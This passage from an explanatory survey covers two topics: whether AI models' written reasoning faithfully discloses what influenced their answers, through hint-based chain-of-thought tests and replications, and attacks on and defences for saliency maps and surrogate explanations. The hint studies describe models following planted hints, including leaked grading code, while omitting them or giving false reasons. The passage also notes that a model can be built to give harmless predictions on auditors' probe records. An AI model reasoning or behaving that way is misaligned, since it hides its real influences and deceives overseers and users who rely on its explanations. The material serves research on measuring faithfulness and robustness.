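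The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and still argue for the answer on other grounds. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that disclosure is not an objective property of a model. The two methods also rank the models differently in his results, although he says in *Lie to Me* that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 by keywords and panel (98.9%) and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

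Young's sixth hint moved the target option to first place in the question itself. It changed only 186 answers in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. A pattern has more effect when the model sees it repeated. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw ten examples in which a black square marked the answer. It then chose a wrong answer marked with the square 24% of the time.

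Many users see only the final reply. A rougher keyword search in Young's study found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

### Has disclosure improved?

The rate rose within two model families, at least on Young's test with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It went from 74.8% for DeepSeek's R1 to 89.9% for the newer V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% for Qwen's QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

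The Redwood replication covered 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found the opposite trend at OpenAI. GPT-5 disclosed hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, which could have left out mentions of the hints. The replication also found that every Claude model still followed hints, although Anthropic had written in several system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that such tests no longer worked because its models had largely stopped using them. An automated research system ran the experiments, which a human designed, and the author was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions are right.

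The new disclosure rates are not comparable with those from 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had measured 39% for the same model. The Redwood replication also produced a much higher rate, and part of the difference came from the model used to judge the transcripts. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the rate was close to the 2025 figure, but with Claude Opus 4.8 it was much higher on the same transcripts. In one transcript, about a patient who refuses insulin, leaked grading code pointed to a wrong answer. Both judges agreed that R1 had mentioned the code but disagreed about whether its answer depended on it.

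### Inferring influence from a changed answer

The testers infer a hint's influence only from a switch to the hinted option, and models would have made some of those switches anyway. In the Redwood replication, all 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. But correct hints counted only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get those right on a second try without a hint. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Dropping every question that a model solved without a hint in any of five attempts narrowed the gap to 19 points. Nearly half of the original gap may therefore have come from models solving the problem without using the hint.

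A hint can also affect the model's reasoning without changing its answer. If the model was already likely to answer (B), a hint pointing to (B) may cause it to stop checking that answer. The test excludes such cases because the answer doesn't change.

The disclosure rate also doesn't reflect how often a model follows hints. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3% of the hints it followed and Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed 39.7%, but Qwen followed hints in 44.6% of runs and Seed in 22.4%. Multiplying each model's rate of following hints by the share it left undisclosed shows that both followed a hint without disclosing it in about 14% of runs, so someone worried about hidden influences would have little reason to prefer Qwen.

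Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. They counted an influence as disclosed only if the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model had a lower disclosure rate when the text came from a tool, with differences ranging from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B on a scale from 0 to 1. Rates were also lower when the model had to infer the user's view from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

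Coincidence could explain part of this difference. Each question appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that took a side without using the cue could match it up to half the time. The match rate was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model already took a firm stance without a cue, which helps but doesn't establish that the cue determined which side the model took. If cues from tools affect the answer less, more of their matches are coincidences, and in those cases a chain of thought that mentions no tailoring would be accurate.

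### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint given in the prompt may still be accurate in everything it includes. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since no short text can cover everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. They also found that giving a model more computation when it answers greatly increases how often its chain of thought mentions the hint.

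*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a model may leave the hint out of its chain of thought without trying to hide it. Each sentence in a chain of thought tends to help the model reach its answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. The hint may instead bias the reasoning slightly at several points. In that case the written steps did help produce the answer, and they omit only the hint's influence on them.

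That is a reasonable defence of some omissions, but it wouldn't help a loan applicant who needs to know that the order of the options on a form decided her case. It also doesn't apply to explanations that give a false cause. In the Mars example, the model would have argued for whichever option was labelled (A), so the claim about nitrogen did not affect its answer.

A researcher can test whether a model's stated reason affects its answer by changing the reason and seeing whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after a step is made wrong, it probably didn't depend on that step. Young reports that the results varied substantially from task to task, so a chain of thought may contribute to the answer on some tasks but not on others.

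In an experiment on information that conflicts with what a model has learned, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that the same model wrote when two prompts led it to opposite answers to a question. The comparison left out sentences that attributed the answer to a source. The reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. Reasons that fit both answers equally well can't be what decided between them. However, the deciding reason may have been in the removed sentences, and two texts about the same question will share much of their content even when their answers differ.

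### Different reasons for the same answer

Rewording a prompt can also change a model's stated reasons without changing its answer, which is closer to what happens with saliency maps. Measuring this effect requires a baseline, because the reasons can change even when the prompt stays the same. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name the three most important features behind a decision, then repeated the identical request. When the models could use their own words, 86% to 93% of the three positions had different text the second time. When they had to choose from a fixed list of feature names, about 24% did. Most of the apparent instability was therefore in the wording. The remaining 24% can include features that only changed rank, since swapping the top two changes two of the three positions.

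Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, measured how a model's chain of thought changes when the question is asked in another language. They gave six models problems in general academic subjects, science and common sense in seven languages, and compared the chains of thought from two languages only where both answers were correct. Their main score matches each step in one chain with the most similar step in the other. A score of 0 means the steps are no more alike than unrelated sentences, and 1 means they are about as close as a sentence and its translation.

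The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across the models and data sets. On the academic questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had usable, correct answers in both languages for 81% of the comparisons, and its reasons scored 0.57. When Sun and colleagues instead paraphrased questions in English, the two English texts agreed more closely than texts in different languages in every case tested, but still not fully.

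One extra step in otherwise similar arguments can produce a score of about 0.57. For example, an English answer might have two steps that match steps in the Hindi answer at 0.8 and 0.6, while the Hindi answer has a third step whose best match is only 0.1. The averages are then 0.7 for the English steps and 0.5 for the Hindi ones, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.58. Sun and colleagues also found that the match was weakest at the step stating the answer, which is the one thing both texts were known to share, so some of the low scores may come from how the method compares sentences. Sun and colleagues describe the results as divergence rather than failure.

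Comparing whole texts is not a good alternative to comparing them step by step. Sun and colleagues also scored the overall similarity of each pair, which averaged 0.77 to 0.86. Of the pairs in the top quarter on this score, between 52% and 67% fell outside the top quarter on the step-by-step score, compared with the 75% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Bilingual readers' judgments agreed with the step-by-step score.

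In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two database records described the same thing. Their explanations of what would have changed the decision often disagreed between prompt styles, even though the prediction was the same. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) found in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* that consistency can be compared fairly only within one type of change, so the entity resolution results can't be compared directly with those for translation or repeated requests.

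Limiting the comparison to cases where the answer stayed the same also leaves out the questions whose answers are least stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that paraphrasing a question often changed whether a model answered it correctly.

### Fluent steps on unfamiliar tasks

Written reasoning can also fail to match the answer when the task is new. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result. They got the whole sequence right 100% of the time on familiar combinations,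 but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations.

Scoring the intermediate step and the answer separately shows what went wrong. In the table, "rotate" is the alphabet operation and "shift" moves the first letter. The last two columns give the share of test cases that were exactly right.

| New task | Correct sequence for ABCD | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
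| Rotate, rotate | ABCD → NOPQ → ABCD | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift, rotate (trained only on rotate, shift) | ABCD → BCDA → OPQN | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute both results to the models following the most similar combination from training. For "rotate, rotate", that would be "rotate, shift", which gives NOPQ and then OPQN, so the first step is right but the answer is wrong. For "shift, rotate", it would also be "rotate, shift". The first step, NOPQ, is then wrong, but the answer, OPQN, is right because the two operations give the same result in either order.

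They call the correct answers with wrong steps unfaithful, but this confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the model really did rotate first and then shift, its written steps are wrong for the task but describe its computation accurately.

Small models trained on letter puzzles may reveal little about large ones trained on ordinary text. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. This addresses the concern about size but not the one about the task, because the larger models were still learning an artificial skill from narrow data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language. Some of the failures were also inevitable, because the hardest condition tested operations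 that had never appeared in training, so the models had no way to learn what those operations did. Adding about 0.015% of unfamiliar examples to the fine-tuning data was generally enough for a model to learn the new combination quickly.

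## Can explanations be made robust, and does robust prediction suffice?

Developers already have a standard way to make predictions more robust, called adversarial training. If it made explanations robust too, nobody would need a separate defence. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, sets out the method as two alternating steps. The first step attacks the current network. For a training input x with correct label y, it looks for

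x† = the input within distance ε of x that maximises L(θ; x†, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a measure of its error. The second step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked inputs:

θ_new = θ − λ · (average of ∇L(θ; x†, y) over a batch of inputs),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights and λ sets the size of the adjustment. The developer then attacks the updated network and repeats both steps many times, because each adjustment changes the network's weak points.

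Neither formula includes a term for explanations, so any benefit to them is a side effect. There is reason to expect a benefit for Shapley values, because Lin and colleagues proved that these values can't change quickly if the output doesn't. But how quickly a gradient changes also depends on the network's curvature, which a limit on the output doesn't constrain.

### Why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

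The saliency map of an ordinary image network often looks like scattered dots. In the map of a more robust network, shapes from the photograph appear. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier, which multiplies the image x by a list of weights z and labels it by the sign of the total. They define robustness as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, which for this classifier is

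ρ(x) = |x · z| / ‖z‖.

They define the alignment between an image and its saliency map as

α(x) = |x · ∇S| / ‖∇S‖,

where ∇S is the gradient of the score. For an image of a given length, alignment is highest when the map is proportional to the image. The gradient of a linear classifier is z, so the two formulas are identical and robustness equals alignment.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values (3, 4). A classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores the second pixel. Its decision boundary is 3 away from the image, and its saliency map is (1, 0). A classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) has its boundary 5 away, and its saliency map, (0.6, 0.8), is proportional to the image.

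In a neural network, robustness and alignment can differ. Etmann and colleagues prove only that an estimate of robustness is at most the alignment of a map for the difference between two competing classes, plus a remainder from the network's constant terms. A robust network with a small remainder must therefore have a well-aligned map, but a network with a well-aligned map may still be easy to fool.

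Penalizing large gradients during training makes a network's predictions more robust. In networks trained this way, typical alignment rose with typical robustness on ImageNet photographs. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the opposite direction, from explanations to predictions. They took saliency maps from an adversarially trained network and trained new networks to have gradients similar to those maps. This made the new networks' predictions more robust on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires a network that is already robust.

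Alignment only measures how much a map resembles the input. A tool that returned each photograph as its own saliency map would have perfect alignment for any network, even one with random weights. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In a digit image, the background has a value of zero. If a network recognises a digit partly by the absence of ink in some spot, a map that highlights that spot is informative, but the highlighting lowers its alignment.

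### Clearer maps can be just as fragile

The two linear classifiers also show that alignment is separate from stability. Each classifier's gradient is the same for every input, so both maps are perfectly stable. However, one classifier is much more robust, and its map looks much more like the image.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found a similar separation between robust prediction and robust explanation in a neural network. They trained one small MNIST network in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training, then attacked the saliency maps of both while keeping the labels fixed. On average, 57.3% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 25% expected by chance. The adversarially trained network's maps were high-quality but hardly any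 more stable, so robust prediction was clearly not enough here. However, this was one small network and a fairly strong attack, equivalent to moving every pixel by about a third of a standard deviation.

Penalizing changes in the explanation during training worked much better. Levine and colleagues added a second term to the loss, the squared distance between an image's saliency map and the map of a copy altered to change that map. The overlap under the same attack rose to more than 80%, and accuracy fell only slightly.

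Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested whether robust networks have better attribution maps on unaltered photographs. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks. Two of their tests measured whether a map falls on the box people drew around the main object. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better on these tests with gradient-based methods, which in the paper's grouping include integrated gradients and SHAP. The difference was not significant with Grad-CAM or with methods such as LIME that hide parts of the picture.

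The box tests assume that a network uses the object to choose its label. If the network uses the background instead, a faithful map should miss the box, so these tests are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

In Nourelahi and colleagues' two tests of faithfulness, insertion favoured ordinary networks and deletion favoured robust ones, whichever type of attribution method they used. They link this to confidence, which averaged 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a robust one. Both tests average the probability of the class as pixels are added (insertion) or removed (deletion). Suppose two networks respond in the same pattern, each averaging half its confidence on the full image, but that confidence is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.25. The less confident network looks worse at insertion, where high scores are good, and better at deletion,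 where low scores are good, even though the maps are equally accurate. Dividing each score by the network's confidence on the full image would remove the difference in this example.

Adversarial training is also expensive in accuracy. These are the figures for some of the networks in the study:

| Network | Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.4% |
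| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 77.1% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 66.1% | 41.8% |

AdvProp, which trains on both ordinary and attacked images, avoids the loss of accuracy, but Nourelahi and colleagues found that its maps were no better than those of adversarially trained networks. According to Cresswell, adversarial training can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes and make it easier for an outsider to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

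### Would the benefit extend beyond images?

All of these experiments used images, and part of the benefit is specific to images, because a saliency map is easier to read when it resembles a photograph. A loan applicant would learn nothing from a list of scores that resembled her application.

Alignment also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every thousand pounds of income and 0.05 for every year in a job. For an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and 10 years in her job, the cosine similarity between her record, (50, 10), and the gradient, (0.01, 0.05), is 0.38. If the lender records income in pounds instead, the record becomes (50,000, 10), the gradient becomes (0.00001, 0.05) and the similarity falls to 0.0004. Neither the model nor its robustness to real changes in her circumstances has changed. Etmann and colleagues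 note a milder version of this problem in images, where alignment changes with the colour space and the normalisation.

The argument about Shapley values is more likely to carry over, because it depends only on how fast the output changes. But before training, the developer would still have to decide how large a change in income counts as equal to a year in a job.

### Fitting a surrogate to the worst shift

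Lakkaraju and colleagues apply the idea of adversarial training directly to the explanation. An ordinary surrogate E minimises its average disagreement with the model B on the training data. Theirs minimises the disagreement after the worst shift in a chosen set:

min over E of [ max over δ in Δ of the average of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ].

Here δ is a shift added to every record, Δ is the set of allowed shifts, and ℓ measures the disagreement. The worst shift for a whole data set can be too hard to compute, so they minimise an upper bound in which each record gets its own worst shift:

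min over E of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ].

The set Δ limits both the change in any one feature and the total change across features, so it covers shifts in which a few features change a lot or many change a little. For a linear surrogate, the algorithm takes a record, estimates which allowed shift would increase the disagreement most, and adjusts the surrogate's coefficients to reduce the disagreement there. A set of rules has no gradient, so the algorithm draws several shifts at random and scores each rule by the worst of them.

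In the earlier example of two perfectly correlated features, a surrogate that used x1 always agreed with a model that used x2. The new objective would expose this surrogate, because moving x2 alone from just above zero to just below changes the model's prediction but not the surrogate's.

This objective rewards the surrogate for changing whenever the model does, whereas most of the other defences reward an explanation for staying the same. A constant surrogate therefore has no advantage unless the model is constant too. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst disagreement is at most ε, a small change to one feature changes the outputs of the surrogate and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

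The surrogates were tested on the same people used to test LIME, SHAP and MUSE. The table lists fidelity on the original group, then on the new one.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, for comparison | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| One robust linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Several robust linear models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
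| Several robust rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The single robust linear model had the smallest percentage fall in fidelity, the paper's measure of robustness, at between 0% and 3.3%. But its fidelity fell little because it was low to begin with, and on the new group it was never higher than SHAP's. The convincing result comes from the surrogates made of several models, one for each cluster of similar people. Of these, the rule sets had higher fidelity than LIME, SHAP and MUSE on all three data sets, before and after the shift.

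In another experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a linear model, so they could compare the explanations with the model's true coefficients. They trained the model on bail records from one state and built the explanations from the other state's records. The robust surrogate's coefficients were 2.69 away from the true ones, compared with 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. This is unusually direct evidence of faithfulness, though only for a simple model.

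The main drawback is that somebody has to choose Δ. If it is too small, it won't cover the shift that actually happens. If it is too large, it will include impossible people, such as someone whose income has changed but whose tax hasn't, and the surrogate will use part of its limited capacity to imitate the model's behaviour on them.

### Guaranteeing part of a saliency map

Certified defences exist for explanations as well as for predictions. An early one by Lee and colleagues gives a distance within which the gradient map of a ReLU network stays exactly the same, because the input remains within one linear piece. Levine and colleagues guarantee less, but for a much wider range of maps. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, has three steps:

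1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of σ.
2. Compute the saliency map of each copy, and replace the highest-scoring pixels (the top 10%, for example) with 1 and the rest with 0.
3. Average the results, so that each pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top.

Averaging over noise limits how fast these scores can change. If an attacker moves the image a straight-line distance of at most ρ, then pixel i is certain to stay ahead of pixel j if their original scores satisfy

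Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ hⱼ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.90 can't fall behind any pixel that scored below about 0.84.

To guarantee that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels will stay there, the method compares the 60th-highest score with the 140th. If fewer than 60 stayed, at least 41 others would have replaced them. The lowest-ranked of those must have started in 141st place or below and overtaken one of the original top 60, which is impossible if the gap between the 60th and 140th scores is large enough.

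The scores are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has to allow for error. With 50 copies, the usual number for SmoothGrad, two pixels' scores would have to be at least 0.79 apart on a scale of 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error in each score to 0.031. In the example, the limit of 0.84 becomes 0.76. The guarantee then holds with a probability of 95%, but each explanation requires computing 8,192 gradients.

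On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues certified the overlap of the top 20% of pixels against attacks of up to 0.03, with brightness running from 0 to 1. They plot the results as curves and describe them as non-vacuous. Ordinary SmoothGrad, rescaled so that the theorem applied, gave vacuous guarantees, and a variant that averages squared gradients never got above 0.00023. Another of their theorems implies that, with σ = 0.2 and 8,192 noisy copies, a pixel in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is certain to stay in the top 31%.

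The certificate's budget is a more serious limit. Digital photographs usually have 256 brightness levels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.03 allows at most 58 of the 150,528 values to change by one level each. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, can move the image about 400 times as far. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the attacks that prompted the research.

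Saliency maps can be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. Levine and colleagues also attacked a slightly softened version of their method on CIFAR-10, and it kept significantly more of its top pixels than SmoothGrad did. The squared-gradient variant did about as well as the softened version, even though its certificates on ImageNet had been close to zero.

A certificate, like other evidence of stability, doesn't show that a map is faithful. A tool that highlighted the same central block of pixels in every photograph would get a guarantee for all but one of them.

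Smoothing can also hide real changes in the model. In the max(x1, x2) example, the gradient flipped from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between two nearby inputs. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). These averages reasonably summarize the effect of changing the features by about 0.2, but they no longer show that only the larger number counts at each point. If a lender's model switched from income to savings at some threshold, a smoothed explanation for an applicant near the threshold would give weight to both. Replacing scores with 1 and 0 loses still more information, since a pixel barely in the top 10% counts as much as one with a gradient a hundred times larger.

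### Matching the map of a mixed image

Li and colleagues, who measured the fall in fidelity on wildlife photographs from new locations, also proposed a training method to reduce it. The method blends two training photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations, for instance 70% of one and 30% of the other, and blends their Grad-CAM maps in the same proportions. If a spot scores 0.8 on the first map and 0.2 on the second, its blended score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The network is trained to produce a map for the blended photograph that matches the blended map.

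The idea is that a network can meet this requirement more easily by relying on the animal, which appears in both photographs, than by relying on a tree that appears in only one. Nobody has to mark the animal. The table compares how this method and ordinary training perform on data from unfamiliar sources.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixed maps | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, mixed maps |
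|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 46.1% | 53.0% | 0.584 | 0.644 |
| VLCS photographs | 77.5% | 79.5% | 0.819 | 0.840 |

Both the predictions and the explanations improved, so making explanations more robust need not reduce accuracy. However, the accuracy figures for ordinary training come from the earlier benchmark study, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. Training also took longer (33 minutes instead of 18 in one comparison).

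A network can meet the requirement perfectly by giving every pixel the same score, because blending two such maps produces the same uniform map. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the total size of the scores, to push the network towards maps that highlight only a few places. They tested each part separately on one of the four VLCS collections. The consistency loss measures how much the two maps differ, so lower is better.

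| Training | Consistency loss | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Mixed maps only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The size penalty alone produced the most consistent maps, along with the lowest fidelity and accuracy. Maps with scores close to zero can't be far apart, so the network probably met the test by shrinking its maps. (The paper's main results give a consistency loss of 0.229 for the full method on this collection, which doesn't fit the 0.773 here.)

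The same thing happened elsewhere in the paper. CGC, which also trains for consistent heat maps, reduced the consistency loss on the wildlife photographs from 1.000 to 0.387, but its fidelity was only about half that of ordinary training. In the experiment on built-up land, the new method cut the consistency loss for Russia from 0.556 to 0.000005, which is almost perfect consistency. But the explanations went from nearly opposite to the experts' models to nearly unrelated to them, with agreement rising from −0.856 to only 0.130.

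Across all nine regions, the method raised average agreement from −0.113 to 0.471 and reduced prediction error by 18.5%. But judging by the consistency loss alone, one would wrongly conclude that Russia was among its greatest successes.

### Guiding the map during adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined several of these ideas. For each training photograph, their method finds an altered copy that increases the network's classification error. It penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two images and between their Grad-CAM maps. It also compares the original's map with a guide to the regions the network should use, and adds mixing and size penalties like those of Li and colleagues.

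Guides drawn by people are expensive, so Chen and colleagues used a greyscale version of the photograph, which treats bright pixels as important. For a black dog on snow, it would direct the network to the snow. When they used human-drawn guides instead, accuracy on one unfamiliar collection rose from 46.6% to 56.8%, so the greyscale guide was evidently a poor substitute.

They support the method with a lemma about two images that show the same object against different backgrounds:

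change in output ≤ b · D + (κ/2) · D².

D is the distance between the two backgrounds, b is how steeply the output changes with the background at the first image, and κ limits how fast the explanation can change. The lemma assumes that every image divides neatly into object features and background features, that only the object determines the correct label, and that the output and the explanation both change at a limited rate.

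The proof also treats the explanation as the gradient, but the experiments use Grad-CAM, and a stable Grad-CAM map doesn't guarantee a stable gradient. Their network, ResNet-50, contains ReLUs, so its gradient jumps at corners and has no finite κ. Even for a smooth network, the second term can be large. If 100,000 background values each differ by 0.2, D² is 4,000, and κ would have to be below 0.00025 to keep that term under 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe their networks as "provably" more stable than adversarially trained ones, but the lemma doesn't show that their training makes b or κ smaller.

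The experimental results for predictions are much stronger. The table shows accuracy when an attacker with full access to the network changes each pixel by up to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels.

| Data | Ordinary training | Mixed maps (Li and colleagues) | Full method | Full method without the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 77.4% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
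| SUN09 | 7.0% | 5.9% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 13.1% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 40.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 55.3% | 62.4% |

Mixing maps gave little protection against attack on most of these data sets, so training explanations to be robust to a new location doesn't necessarily make predictions robust to attack. The last column shows that the guide added almost nothing to robustness and sometimes reduced it.

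Chen and colleagues argue that the guide is worth including because it improves the explanations, but in their own results, adding it improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight data sets and sufficiency on only two. They illustrate the benefit with Caltech101 and Location 46, both among the four where comprehensiveness improved.

The experiments did not include a version without the penalty on changes in the Grad-CAM map, or a comparison with ordinary adversarial training. The results therefore cannot show whether stabilising the explanation helped the predictions or whether the improvement came entirely from training on attacked images.

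The method also had the best average rank when networks trained on one collection of photographs were tested on another. However, some of the figures for competing methods look like copying errors. The method of Li and colleagues got 34.75% both when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 and when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. Two more pairs of its figures match in the same way, and the same three pairs match for SGDrop, another competing method.

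### Which defences faced an attacker who knew about them?

A defence can appear strong because nobody designed an attack for it, as happened with early detectors of adversarial images. The table shows how each defence was tested.

| Defence | Test | Did an attacker target the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for labels (Levine and colleagues) | Attack on gradient maps | Yes |
| Training on attacked maps (Levine and colleagues) | The attack used in training | Yes |
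| Sparsified SmoothGrad (Levine and colleagues) | Attack on a softened version, through a substitute network | Yes |
| Robust surrogates (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | New groups of people, random noise | No |
| Mixed maps (Li and colleagues) | New locations and regions | No |
| Explanation-guided training (Chen and colleagues) | Attacks on labels, new collections | No |

The attack on Sparsified SmoothGrad took the smoothing into account but was indirect. Scores of 1 and 0 give an attacker no gradient to follow, so Levine and colleagues attacked the softened version and computed the steps on a separately trained network with smooth activation functions. A better attack might do more damage. The certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, but only for tiny changes. The network trained on attacked maps was tested against the same attack used in training, so its overlap of more than 80% may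 not hold against a different one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their surrogates to withstand changes in the data, and their experiments test this. A dishonest model supplier would be a harder test, because the method learns from the model's predictions on shifted records, some of them unrealistic. Slack and colleagues have shown that a classifier can be built to detect such unrealistic records and give harmless predictions on them.

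Chen and colleagues used strong attacks, but only to change the label. Their only evidence that the explanations stay stable is a set of heat maps for three photographs of dogs. A proper test would give the attacker the same access and the same budget of 0.02, keep the label fixed, and search for the image that changes the Grad-CAM map most.

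## Why has research on predictions moved further ahead?

Only half of those defences faced an attacker who targeted the explanation, whereas researchers have written thousands of papers on attacking and defending predictions.

### How large is the gap?

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered. Carlini (2018) put the list at more than 1,000 papers when he last updated his reading guide in November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025.

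Baniecki (2020) maintains a list of papers on attacks and defenses for explanations, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable AI*. Its section on attacks had 30 papers when he last updated the list in November 2024.

The two totals aren't comparable, because Carlini's list is unfiltered and Baniecki chose his papers by hand. Carlini's list probably also includes some attacks on explanations. A fairer comparison requires one search that covers both topics. Tocchetti and colleagues searched for robustness papers from 2012 to mid-2022, using terms that included "explainability" and "interpretability". The part of their survey on the robustness of explanations cites 13 works, about 3% of the 380 papers they summarised. The share may be nearer 5%, because they moved about 30% of the papers to a supplement. The benchmarks they describe test predictions, and in one case fairness, but not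 explanations.

Researchers have studied explanations extensively. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a literature review, found 18,254 papers on the subject. But researchers have rarely studied what happens to explanations when conditions change.

Research on predictions started earlier. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for deep networks in a 2013 preprint, and Ghorbani and colleagues described an attack on explanations in 2017. The timeline in Lorenz (2024) includes five other common attacks on predictions that had appeared by then. But a head start of four years can't explain the whole gap. Carlini's list had more than 1,000 papers six years after the preprint by Szegedy and colleagues, while Baniecki's had 30 seven years after the one by Ghorbani and colleagues. Even a very selective list would probably be longer than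 Baniecki's if the two fields had grown at the same rate.

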